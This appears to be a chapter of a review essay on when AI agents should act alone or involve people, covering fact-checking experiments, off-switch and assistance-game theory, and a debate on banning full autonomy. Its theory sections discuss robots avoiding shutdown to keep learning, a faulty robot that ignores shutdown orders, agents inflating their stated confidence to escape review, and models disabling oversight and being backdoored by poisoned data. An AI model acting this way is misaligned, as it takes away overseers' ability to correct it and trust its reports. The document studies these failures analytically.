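In Amin and colleagues' model, the best arrangement depends on how much the AI's information overlaps with the human's. When overlap is low, advice helps even people who neglect the correlation between the AI's information and their own, until the AI becomes good enough to do better alone. When overlap is moderate, a weak AI's advice does harm, so it is best to withhold it until the AI improves. When overlap is high, showing people the advice is never best, and the human should decide alone until the AI is good enough to take over completely.

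They conclude that automation eventually becomes the best option if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. But their model compares only a human alone, an AI alone and a human who sees the AI's advice. It leaves out arrangements in which software combines the human's and the AI's opinions, as in the last row of the table, or divides the cases between them.

### An experiment on fact-checking

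Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested several arrangements on the same task. They paid online participants to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. Participants could search the web and earned a bonus for accuracy. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers adjusted its probabilities so that, for example, 70 percent of the statements it rated 70 percent likely to be true were true.

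In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements after seeing the AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. They were right 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 73.3 percent if they had copied the AI. The difference varied widely with the AI's confidence. When the AI was completely unsure, people were right about 62 percent of the time and the AI 50 percent. When its estimate was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, people would have done better to copy it.

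Agarwal and colleagues used these results to design a policy that automated cases where the AI was confident and left the uncertain ones to people. In the second stage, they tested it against four alternatives, and each participant judged eight statements under each policy. The table shows the main results. The last column gives estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model with web access.

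| Arrangement | What it measures | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | V-alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Person decides without seeing the AI's probability | V-defer | 68.9% | – |
| Person decides after seeing it | V-defer | 72.3% | 83.0% |
| AI decides confident cases, person decides the rest without seeing it | V-select | 74.7% | – |
| AI decides confident cases, person decides the rest after seeing it | V-select | 74.9% | 86.7% |
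| Software combines both assessments | V-consult | 75.3% | – |

With GPT-4o, letting people make every decision was worse than full automation, even when they saw the AI's probability. Letting people decide only the uncertain cases, and the AI the rest, improved on full automation by 1.6 points, a statistically significant gain, so the people did have useful information. Showing them the AI's probability in the uncertain cases made almost no difference.

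Agarwal and colleagues calculated the figure for V-consult after the experiment. They took the probabilities people had reported after seeing the AI's, and estimated how accurate the best statistical combination of the two would be. This combination was only slightly more accurate than dividing the cases. A live version might do worse if people exaggerated their answers to sway the software.

Correlation neglect can't explain much of the loss, because human and AI assessments were only weakly correlated after accounting for whether the statement was true. Overconfidence mattered far more. Of the statements people called definitely false, 29 percent were true. According to the researchers' model, correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's tendency to give the AI too little weight would raise it by just 0.1. By contrast, an earlier study found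 that radiologists underrated the AI but didn't overrate themselves. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities better but be more suspicious of outside advice.

People also made less effort when the AI seemed sure, spending about 40 percent less time on a statement it rated certainly true than on one it rated 50 percent likely. But in the experiment, this had only a small effect on the quality of their own information.

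### What a better AI changes

Agarwal and colleagues assessed GPT-5.6 Sol without a new experiment with people. They kept their estimate of how accurate people are at each AI probability and replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with the newer model's. The best policy then leaves 13.9 percent of statements to people, down from 45.5 percent with GPT-4o. Its advantage over full automation falls from an estimated 2.3 points to 0.4, because people are barely better than the AI in most of the cases it leaves to them.

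This is nearly a tie between V-select and V-alone, but the estimate assumes that people would do as well on the statements that are hard for GPT-5.6 Sol as on those that were hard for GPT-4o. The remaining statements might be harder for people too, which would make the true gain smaller. Errors in the answer key also make small differences hard to interpret. The researchers checked 20 statements that the new model had supposedly got wrong and found that 12 had an incorrect or ambiguous official answer.

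The estimates also suggest that giving people the final say hurts performance more when the AI is better. In the second stage, people who saw GPT-4o's probability did about 1 point worse than GPT-4o alone. With the newer model, the estimated loss is 3.4 points.

### Finding the cases where people can help

Dividing cases by confidence works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this on a wider range of problems in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long texts and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and more than 420 people without specialist training answered them.

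In the main comparison, the AI got 68.9 percent of 952 questions right, and a majority vote of the people who answered each question got 49.9 percent. The best rules for choosing between the two answers reached 69.3 percent, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone. The experiment was far too small to detect such a difference reliably (Xu and colleagues put the chance at 5.4 percent), so the result doesn't show whether there was any real gain.

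The best rules picked an answer based on how confident the person and the AI each were. These rules require the person's input first, so their score is a limited kind of V-consult. Other rules used only the AI's confidence, so their score measures V-select, and their gains were similarly small.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 percent of the questions, so a perfect rule for dividing the questions between them would have reached about 78 percent accuracy. Most of that gain went unused because the AI's confidence did not reliably indicate when it was wrong. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The near-tie therefore reflects the rules for dividing the questions as much as what people could contribute.

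Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 questions where the AI was least confident, this raised human accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the AI's 37.7 percent. But accuracy rose 17.4 points on the questions the AI got right and only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. People mostly gained by accepting good suggestions, so the higher score is weak evidence that they would catch the AI's mistakes.

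### Can shared mistakes rule out a gain?

Guo and colleagues try to predict when combining two opinions will help. They study rules that use each party's answer and confidence, and measure how often both parties are wrong on the same cases. Their main claim is that if this *error correlation* is above a threshold, no such rule can do better than the more accurate party alone. When both are right only slightly more than half the time, the threshold is roughly equal to their accuracy.

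They checked the claim on 4,000 pairs, each with one person and one AI model, using images from 16 categories. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 points on average from being combined, while the others gained a statistically insignificant 0.3. This supports the general idea that people help more when their mistakes differ from the AI's.

The exact threshold is less convincing. The paper notes that its formula is exact only near 50 percent accuracy, but applies it to experts who are right 75 or 80 percent of the time. If both experts are right 80 percent of the time, the full formula gives a threshold of 3.2, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. The theorem about pairs above the threshold also contradicts itself, because it states both that every rule does strictly worse than the better party and that always following the better party does equally well.

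Neither the rate of agreement nor error correlation, even when measured accurately, shows whether a human's input is redundant. Error correlation with the agent is about 0.74 for the copying doctor and about 0.70 for the specialist who disagreed only when the agent was wrong, but only the specialist adds information the agent doesn't have.

Guo and colleagues' results also don't cover conversations where a person and an agent reach a new answer together. An agent that can ask follow-up questions may learn much more from a person than her first answer and her confidence in it.

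### Agents that choose what to ask

An agent with a tool for asking people has to notice that something is missing and then ask a useful question. Xu and colleagues tested a simple version of this. GPT-5-mini split each problem into about nine smaller questions and answered them. If it was less than 80 percent confident in an answer, it passed that question to a person. It then combined all the answers into a final one, as a consulting agent does.

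The results varied widely. On questions about long texts, the method was 25 points more accurate than people working unaided. Most of that gain probably came from the AI's own work, because it sent people only 0.5 percent of the smaller questions, though they could also override its other answers. On deception detection, the method got every problem wrong. For a suspicious conversation about gardening, for example, the AI might ask people about the gardening advice but never ask whether the speaker was being deceptive, which they could have known.

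How often an agent asks is a poor measure of how much it needs people. An agent may ask rarely because it already has the information or because it doesn't notice what is missing. One way to tell these apart is to give it the same vague instructions with and without the ability to ask, and then complete instructions.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 percent of tasks when it can't ask humans questions, 52 percent when it can, and 70 percent when the instructions are complete. Supplying the missing details would add 20 points, and the agent gains only 2 of them by asking, so the first two scores would be close because of a fault in how it asks. If complete instructions raised its score only to 51 percent, the agent would be right to ask very little.

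An agent can find some missing details without asking anyone. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write input files for scientific simulators. Requests for these files often leave out choices that an expert would fill in by convention. The researchers gave a coding agent a searchable copy of one simulator's documentation, a short list of common terms, and a program that checked its files for errors. On the harder tasks, the average similarity between the agent's files and correct reference files rose from 0.720 to 0.789, mainly because the agent stopped producing empty or invalid files.

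In one task, the agent took about five minutes to match the quality that a human expert reached in about three hours. The expert knew the scientific field but was new to the simulator, so the comparison provides little evidence about what an experienced user could add. Both were also scored against a file that someone had already approved. A scientist with a new project may want something that the agent couldn't learn from the documentation or the usual conventions, and it would then have to ask her.

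## When equal performance would justify full autonomy

Suppose an agent that never asks for help does as well as any arrangement that involves a person. One could argue that people should then let it work alone, but the argument needs four premises:

1. Human input is redundant, or asking for it costs more than it adds.
2. The agent pursues what the human wants.
3. Someone other than the agent can verify both of these claims.
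4. Only outcomes matter.

If all four are true, full autonomy is acceptable, because involving a person wouldn't improve the outcomes and only the outcomes matter. Any one of them can be false while the others are true. For instance, an agent might know everything its user knows and still pursue a different goal, and a fully autonomous agent may still have an off switch.

### How people can lose what they had to add

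If the copying doctor began to examine patients, his input would no longer be redundant. Redundancy depends on the people, the agent and the cases, so doctors' input that is redundant this year may become useful again after their hospital buys a new scanner or a new disease appears. An agent that has stopped asking may not notice the change, which is a reason to keep asking occasionally, as Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm does.

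Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing an AI system erodes the skills oversight requires. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to step in when it fails. An agent that keeps asking for approval also tires people, who start to approve without reading. Experienced programmers who oversee coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct because it passes its tests.

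Loss of skill can make human input look less valuable than it was. The doctor who examines patients is right 70 percent of the time and raises the agent's accuracy from 77.5 to 82.5 percent. Suppose she spends several years approving the agent's diagnoses instead of making her own, and her accuracy falls to 60 percent. The agent also gets 60 percent of the hard scans right, so when the two disagree about one, each is equally likely to be right, and consulting her no longer helps. A hospital that compared the agent's accuracy with and without her at this point would find equal performance and might conclude that it had never needed her.

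The lost skill would matter if the agent later got worse. If a new scanner reduced the agent's accuracy on hard scans to 50 percent, its overall accuracy would fall to 72.5 percent. A doctor who had kept the skill could bring it back up to 82.5 percent, but one whose accuracy on hard scans had dropped to 60 percent could bring it only to 77.5 percent.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on people's approval. Tired people are more likely to approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim, so training can favour such plans, which makes careful review even less likely. Fewer objections may therefore mean either that the agent has improved or that people have stopped checking its plans carefully.

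Proposed remedies include having people record their own judgment before seeing the agent's, planting known errors to check whether reviewers catch them, and giving people regular work without AI. The first also produces the unaided predictions needed for a fair test of redundancy. All three add to the working time needed to keep people involved.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a user to evaluate, while an agent takes many steps that the user has to follow and authorise as they happen. They don't know how fast or how far oversight skills decline. Their evidence includes programmers' own accounts and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures how well someone oversees an agent after years of doing so.

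Fatigue is also an argument for full autonomy, because asking a reviewer who approves everything wastes time and prevents no mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues would respond by improving her working conditions, whereas advocates of full autonomy would stop asking her. Which is better depends partly on how much skill she could recover, and a test of her present performance can't measure that.

### An agent that has learned all it can

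The claim that the agent pursues what the human wants is harder to establish. Assistance games, the family of models that includes the off-switch game, address it indirectly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* explains that the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out uncertain about them and its main evidence is human behaviour. This uncertainty gives the robot a reason to let people stop it.

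*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, objects that this reason disappears once the agent has learned everything it can. If it has learned the wrong thing by then, it will pursue the wrong goal and resist correction.

The article considers an AI that thinks one of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ or U₃, is the right one. To make this concrete, suppose a gardening robot thinks Harriet wants flowers, vegetables or a lawn, each with probability one third. It starts planting flowers and sees her reach for the off switch. It concludes that she doesn't want flowers, so vegetables and a lawn now each have a probability of one half. The robot has five options:

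- π₁: carry on planting flowers.
- π₂: switch to vegetables.
- π₃: switch to a lawn.
- π₄: do whatever is best on average, given its uncertainty.
- π₅: shut down and let Harriet do the gardening.

It prefers to shut down when

0.5 × U₂(u) + 0.5 × U₃(u) < 0.5 × U₂(v₂) + 0.5 × U₃(v₃)

Here u is the garden that π₄ would produce, v₂ is the garden Harriet would make if she wanted vegetables, and v₃ is the one she would make if she wanted a lawn. The left side is the value of π₄, which is at least as good as any of the first three options.

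Suppose the robot could make a garden worth 100 if it knew which of two kinds Harriet wanted. If it has to guess, or plants half of each, the expected value is 50. Harriet knows which kind she wants, but she is a less skilled gardener and would make one worth 70. Since 50 is less than 70, the robot lets her switch it off.

The argument fails if there is a sixth option:

- π₆: avoid being shut down, find out what she wants, and then do it.

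If finding out is easy, this is worth nearly 100, so the robot prefers it to shutting down. When Harriet wants vegetables or a lawn, she also gets a better garden. But suppose she wants a pond, which the robot's model leaves out. The robot will settle on whichever of its possibilities best fits her behaviour, perhaps the lawn. If a lawn is worth nothing to her and she could have made a pond worth 70, she loses 70 because she couldn't stop the robot.

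The problem can arise long before the robot finishes learning. If it can foresee that it will eventually be able to act on better information, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off.

The robot would have no reason to defer to Harriet if we tried to remove the sixth option by making it believe it can never find out what she wants. Shutting down was attractive only because what she does in the garden depends on what she wants, and a robot that watches her can learn from that. If her behaviour revealed nothing about her wishes, the robot would maximise its average estimate of her utility indefinitely, as if it had a fixed goal.

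The article suggests that a solution would need an agent that expects its reasoning about the goal to go wrong, however much evidence it gathers, and that treats people's attempts to stop it as a sign that it has. It is hard to see how to build one, because an agent normally revises its beliefs on new evidence and then trusts the result.

### Russell's reply

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, records an exchange on this objection between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell says that a properly designed agent starts with a broad range of possible goals and narrows it gradually. He says the agent will act cautiously and ask permission as long as it can still learn more, and that it could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true one a probability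 of zero.

Russell also applies the off-switch game to the sixth option, staying on to observe. Observing is an action, and the robot can propose it to the human like any other. If observing might do harm, for example by blocking a railway line, the robot can't be sure the human would allow it and should let her decide. Russell sees no problem with observing if it is guaranteed to be harmless.

Yudkowsky answers that an agent stops investigating when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and then acts on its average estimate. He thinks every learning rule anyone knows how to write down would lead to an estimate so far from what people value that maximising it would be disastrous.

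*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that one action by a perfectly rational person may not reveal her goal to an agent watching her, if the action is also among the best under another goal. Suppose Harriet takes a taxi. If she is in a hurry, the taxi is her only good option, and if she isn't, a tram would be just as good and she picks at random. If Robbie thought the two cases equally likely beforehand, seeing her take the taxi would raise his probability that she is in a hurry only to two thirds. He could still find out by asking her. Russell's agent would ask if it were worthwhile, but Yudkowsky is concerned about what happens when no practical question would help.

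Russell adds that a slight error in an agent's goal may not matter. If pursuing that goal gives people 99.9 percent of the utility they could have had, they will probably do better than they would on their own. This is correct, but it doesn't make the agent willing to shut down, and someone still has to establish that the error is that small. As the blog post concludes, the disagreement depends on whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence would correct. Milli and colleagues showed that this can happen to a simulated robot whose model is missing features, but not how likely it is in a system that considers many more possibilities.

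### A programming error that removes the reason to obey

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example of an agent whose uncertainty doesn't protect people from its designers' mistakes. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an earlier name for assistance games.

A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. There is also a 10 percent chance that a programmer wrote a plus sign instead of a minus, which makes the robot value the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human tells it.

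In 5 percent of cases the robot is faulty and the risky action is worth −50, which lowers the expected payoff by 2.5. The payoff in every other case is at most 2, so the human's overall expected payoff is negative whatever orders she gives. Letting her order a shutdown before the loss occurs doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey.

The result changes if the robot has a separate rule that makes it shut down when told to. The human can then order the safe action first and a shutdown afterwards. A working robot obeys the first order, for a payoff of 1, while a faulty one ignores it but obeys the second, for a payoff of 0. The expected payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

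The theorems about an ideal robot don't apply here because the faulty robot's model is wrong, as it is for Milli and colleagues' robot, whose model is missing features.

A shutdown rule can also fail. A faulty robot will take a route on which nobody can order it to shut down, if there is one. Rewarding the robot heavily for shutting down makes even a working one switch itself off, so the human gets nothing. Setting the reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have earned works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, but not if it leaves the robot slightly better off, for example by providing spare parts from the dismantled switch.

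Carey also finds a gap in the safeguard proposed by Milli and colleagues, in which the robot obeys at first and checks whether its model fits the human's orders. Suppose the human always chooses the better of two actions, but the robot's model treats them as the same action. The robot predicts the human's orders perfectly and passes the check, then starts deciding for itself and performs the worse action every time.

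Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system has serious errors. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's alternative, an agent with no preference between a shorter and a longer run before shutdown. Such an agent could accept being switched off even if it were certain about its goal.

Carey invented the 10 percent chance of error and the loss of 50, so the example shows only that such a failure is possible.

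### When an agent says it needs no help

The people who decide whether to trust an agent could ask it how confident it is. Its answer is weak evidence if it gains by working unsupervised. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study an agent that states its confidence before acting and needs approval to go ahead. Its payoff is

−w_C × (r − p)² + w_A × q(r) × R

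The agent's true chance of success is p, r is the chance it reports, q(r) is the probability of approval, and R is the reward for doing the task. The weights w_C and w_A measure how much the agent gains from accurate reports and from acting on its own.

Suppose a hospital lets the original scan-reading agent decide alone whenever it reports at least 90 percent confidence. It can honestly report that much on the easy scans, where it is right 95 percent of the time. On a hard scan, its true chance of being right is 60 percent. If it reports 90 percent instead, it loses 0.3² × w_C, or 0.09 × w_C, and gains w_A × R. When R is 1, the agent benefits from exaggerating whenever w_A is more than 9 percent of w_C.

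Lovén and colleagues prove that if some tasks fall below the approval threshold, an agent can't combine choosing the best action, reporting its confidence accurately and acting without help on every task, though it can do any two of these. An honest agent could ask for help with those tasks, or replace its best action with a more modest one that it is sure of. An agent that always takes the best action without help has to exaggerate its confidence on those tasks.

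One can detect exaggeration by comparing reported confidence with results. To keep the chance of a wrong verdict below 5 percent in either direction, it is enough to check

2 × ln(1/0.05) / (amount of exaggeration)²

cases. That is about 67 cases for an exaggeration of 30 percentage points, but 2,400 for 5 points and 60,000 for 1 point. The check also requires knowing the correct answer in each case.

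A common check, comparing an agent's average confidence with its accuracy, can fail to show whether the agent is less confident on hard scans. If the agent were right on 77.5 percent of scans and reported 77.5 percent confidence for every one, it would pass this check. But if it consulted a human only when its confidence fell below 75 percent, it would decide every scan alone, including the hard ones.

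The hospital can compensate if it knows the agent's incentives. Suppose it wants the agent to decide alone only when its true chance is at least 80 percent, and w_A × R is 1 percent of w_C. The agent then finds it worthwhile to exaggerate by at most 10 points, so with a threshold of 90 percent it decides alone in exactly the cases the hospital wants. If w_A × R exceeds 4 percent of w_C, no threshold works, because the agent may claim to be certain even when its true chance is below 80 percent.

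Lovén and colleagues describe two ways to get honest reports. Someone can enforce a rule that passes uncertain tasks to a competent person or system, or a separate critic that gains nothing from approval can estimate the chance of success. The critic needs the same information as the agent, and even small errors near the threshold will let some bad cases through. Either way, the agent isn't fully autonomous because it doesn't act alone on the difficult tasks.

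An agent that shared the human's utility would have no reason to exaggerate, but we can't assume that it does when we are checking whether it shares that utility. Inflated reports need not be deliberate lies, since the model describes how training can reward them. An honest agent can also be mistaken. Carey's faulty robot, for example, would sincerely report that it didn't need advice.

### When more autonomy cannot harm the human

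Another way to check an agent is to examine its incentives. Overman and Bayati prove their result about autonomy for a *Markov potential game*, a repeated game in which the payoffs have the following structure:

agent's value = shared part + a part that depends only on the human's policy

human's value = shared part + a part that depends only on the agent's policy

If the agent gains by switching from asking to acting in one situation while the human's policy stays the same, the shared part of the agent's value must have risen, because the second part can't have changed. The human therefore gains too, unless the second part of her value falls by more than the shared part rises. Overman and Bayati rule this out by assuming that the second part of her value never falls when the agent asks less, which they call the *ask-burden assumption*.

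The assumption fails for someone who benefits from answering the agent's questions. If Mitchell and colleagues are right about practice, a doctor may keep her skills partly because the agent makes her work through cases. Suppose the agent raises the shared part by 1 when it acts alone, but she loses 3 from the lack of practice. The agent then gains 1, and she loses 2 overall.

Designers can satisfy both conditions by giving the human and the agent the same reward. In the main version, that reward consists of a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Someone must first specify which actions are unsafe in each situation, and the reward doesn't protect against dangers that person leaves out.

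The guarantee weakens if the rewards are only roughly the same. If each party's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, a change that benefits the agent can reduce the human's total reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, that limit is 40, close to the penalty of 50 for an unsafe step in the lava experiment, so even small differences in reward could allow a serious loss.

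Overman and Bayati also tested their approach on 144 simulated office and household tasks with missing instructions, such as placing a trade without being told what to buy. After training, the agent asked at 99.4 percent of the risky steps and 3.9 percent of the safe ones. However, a language model played the human, and the researchers had built the risks and penalties into the tasks. The experiment shows that two models can learn to divide the work when they share a suitable reward. It doesn't test how well people would oversee such an agent or how a designer would identify the risks in a new task.

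### Consent and accountability

In most of the models, only outcomes matter. Garber and colleagues, for example, give an action the same payoff whether or not the human approves it first, so being asked has no value in itself. If Harriet likes to choose her own hotels, V-alone is lower than they calculate, and an apparent tie may disappear. Adding the value of choosing to her utility can fix this.

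Consent is harder to treat this way. Suppose a medical agent knows for certain that a patient would agree to surgery. Asking her would teach it nothing and wouldn't change the medical result. Many people would still say that operating without her permission wrongs her, since predicting that someone would agree doesn't give anyone the right to go ahead.

A robot can respect consent without asking before every action. Harriet can authorise Robbie to book any hotel below a certain price and withdraw the permission later. Within that limit Robbie could be fully autonomous, as long as it stops when she tells it to. A robot that disabled its off switch would violate her authority even if it made excellent bookings.

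Organisations often keep a person in charge so that someone is accountable for the result. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that tired overseers may end up certifying actions whose consequences they can't anticipate. Such overseers take the blame without having much control. An organisation could instead hold whoever deployed the agent responsible, without requiring anyone to approve each decision.

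### For and against a ban on full autonomy

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, want responsible human oversight to continue indefinitely. They distinguish systems that pursue objectives people have set, systems that adapt to changes in their surroundings, and systems that develop their own objectives. They call a system fully autonomous only if it develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. An agent that reads scans alone but keeps the goal its designers gave it wouldn't count as fully autonomous.

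Several of their twelve arguments therefore concern goals or verification. For example, they cite tests in which advanced models tried to disable oversight when strongly prompted to pursue a goal. They also point out that an attacker can make a network misbehave in chosen cases by inserting a few misleading examples, sometimes fewer than 50, into its training data. The network's overall performance stays the same, so comparing average performance would not reveal the attack.

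They also cite a 2025 analysis by Mitchell and others, which found that risks to people increase with a system's autonomy. As evidence of growing danger, they note that the OECD's count of AI incidents reported in the media rose from under 100 to over 600 after early 2023. But far more people were using AI by then, and journalists were paying it more attention, so the increase doesn't show how much of the harm came from autonomy.

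Other arguments in the paper would apply even to a safe and accurate agent. Adewumi and colleagues say that removing people from the work leaves them without a meaningful contribution and reduces their own autonomy. They would keep human oversight even where full automation is possible and profitable, partly to give workers time to learn new skills. They reply that the objection that people slow progress treats human involvement only as an obstacle.

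But unnecessary deference also harms people. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that giving people the final say over GPT-5.6 Sol's fact-checking would lower accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, or 34 extra mistakes in every 1,000 statements. If a hospital lost as much accuracy on diagnoses, its patients would suffer from the mistakes, while its staff would get the benefits of meaningful work. Some other ways to help workers retrain wouldn't make diagnoses worse.

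It also matters whose decision it is. A patient has authority over her own treatment, including the right to refuse surgery, however accurate the agent is. A reviewer who approves diagnoses for people he has never met has no such right. The reason to keep him is that he might catch a mistake or know something the agent doesn't, and a hospital can test whether he does.
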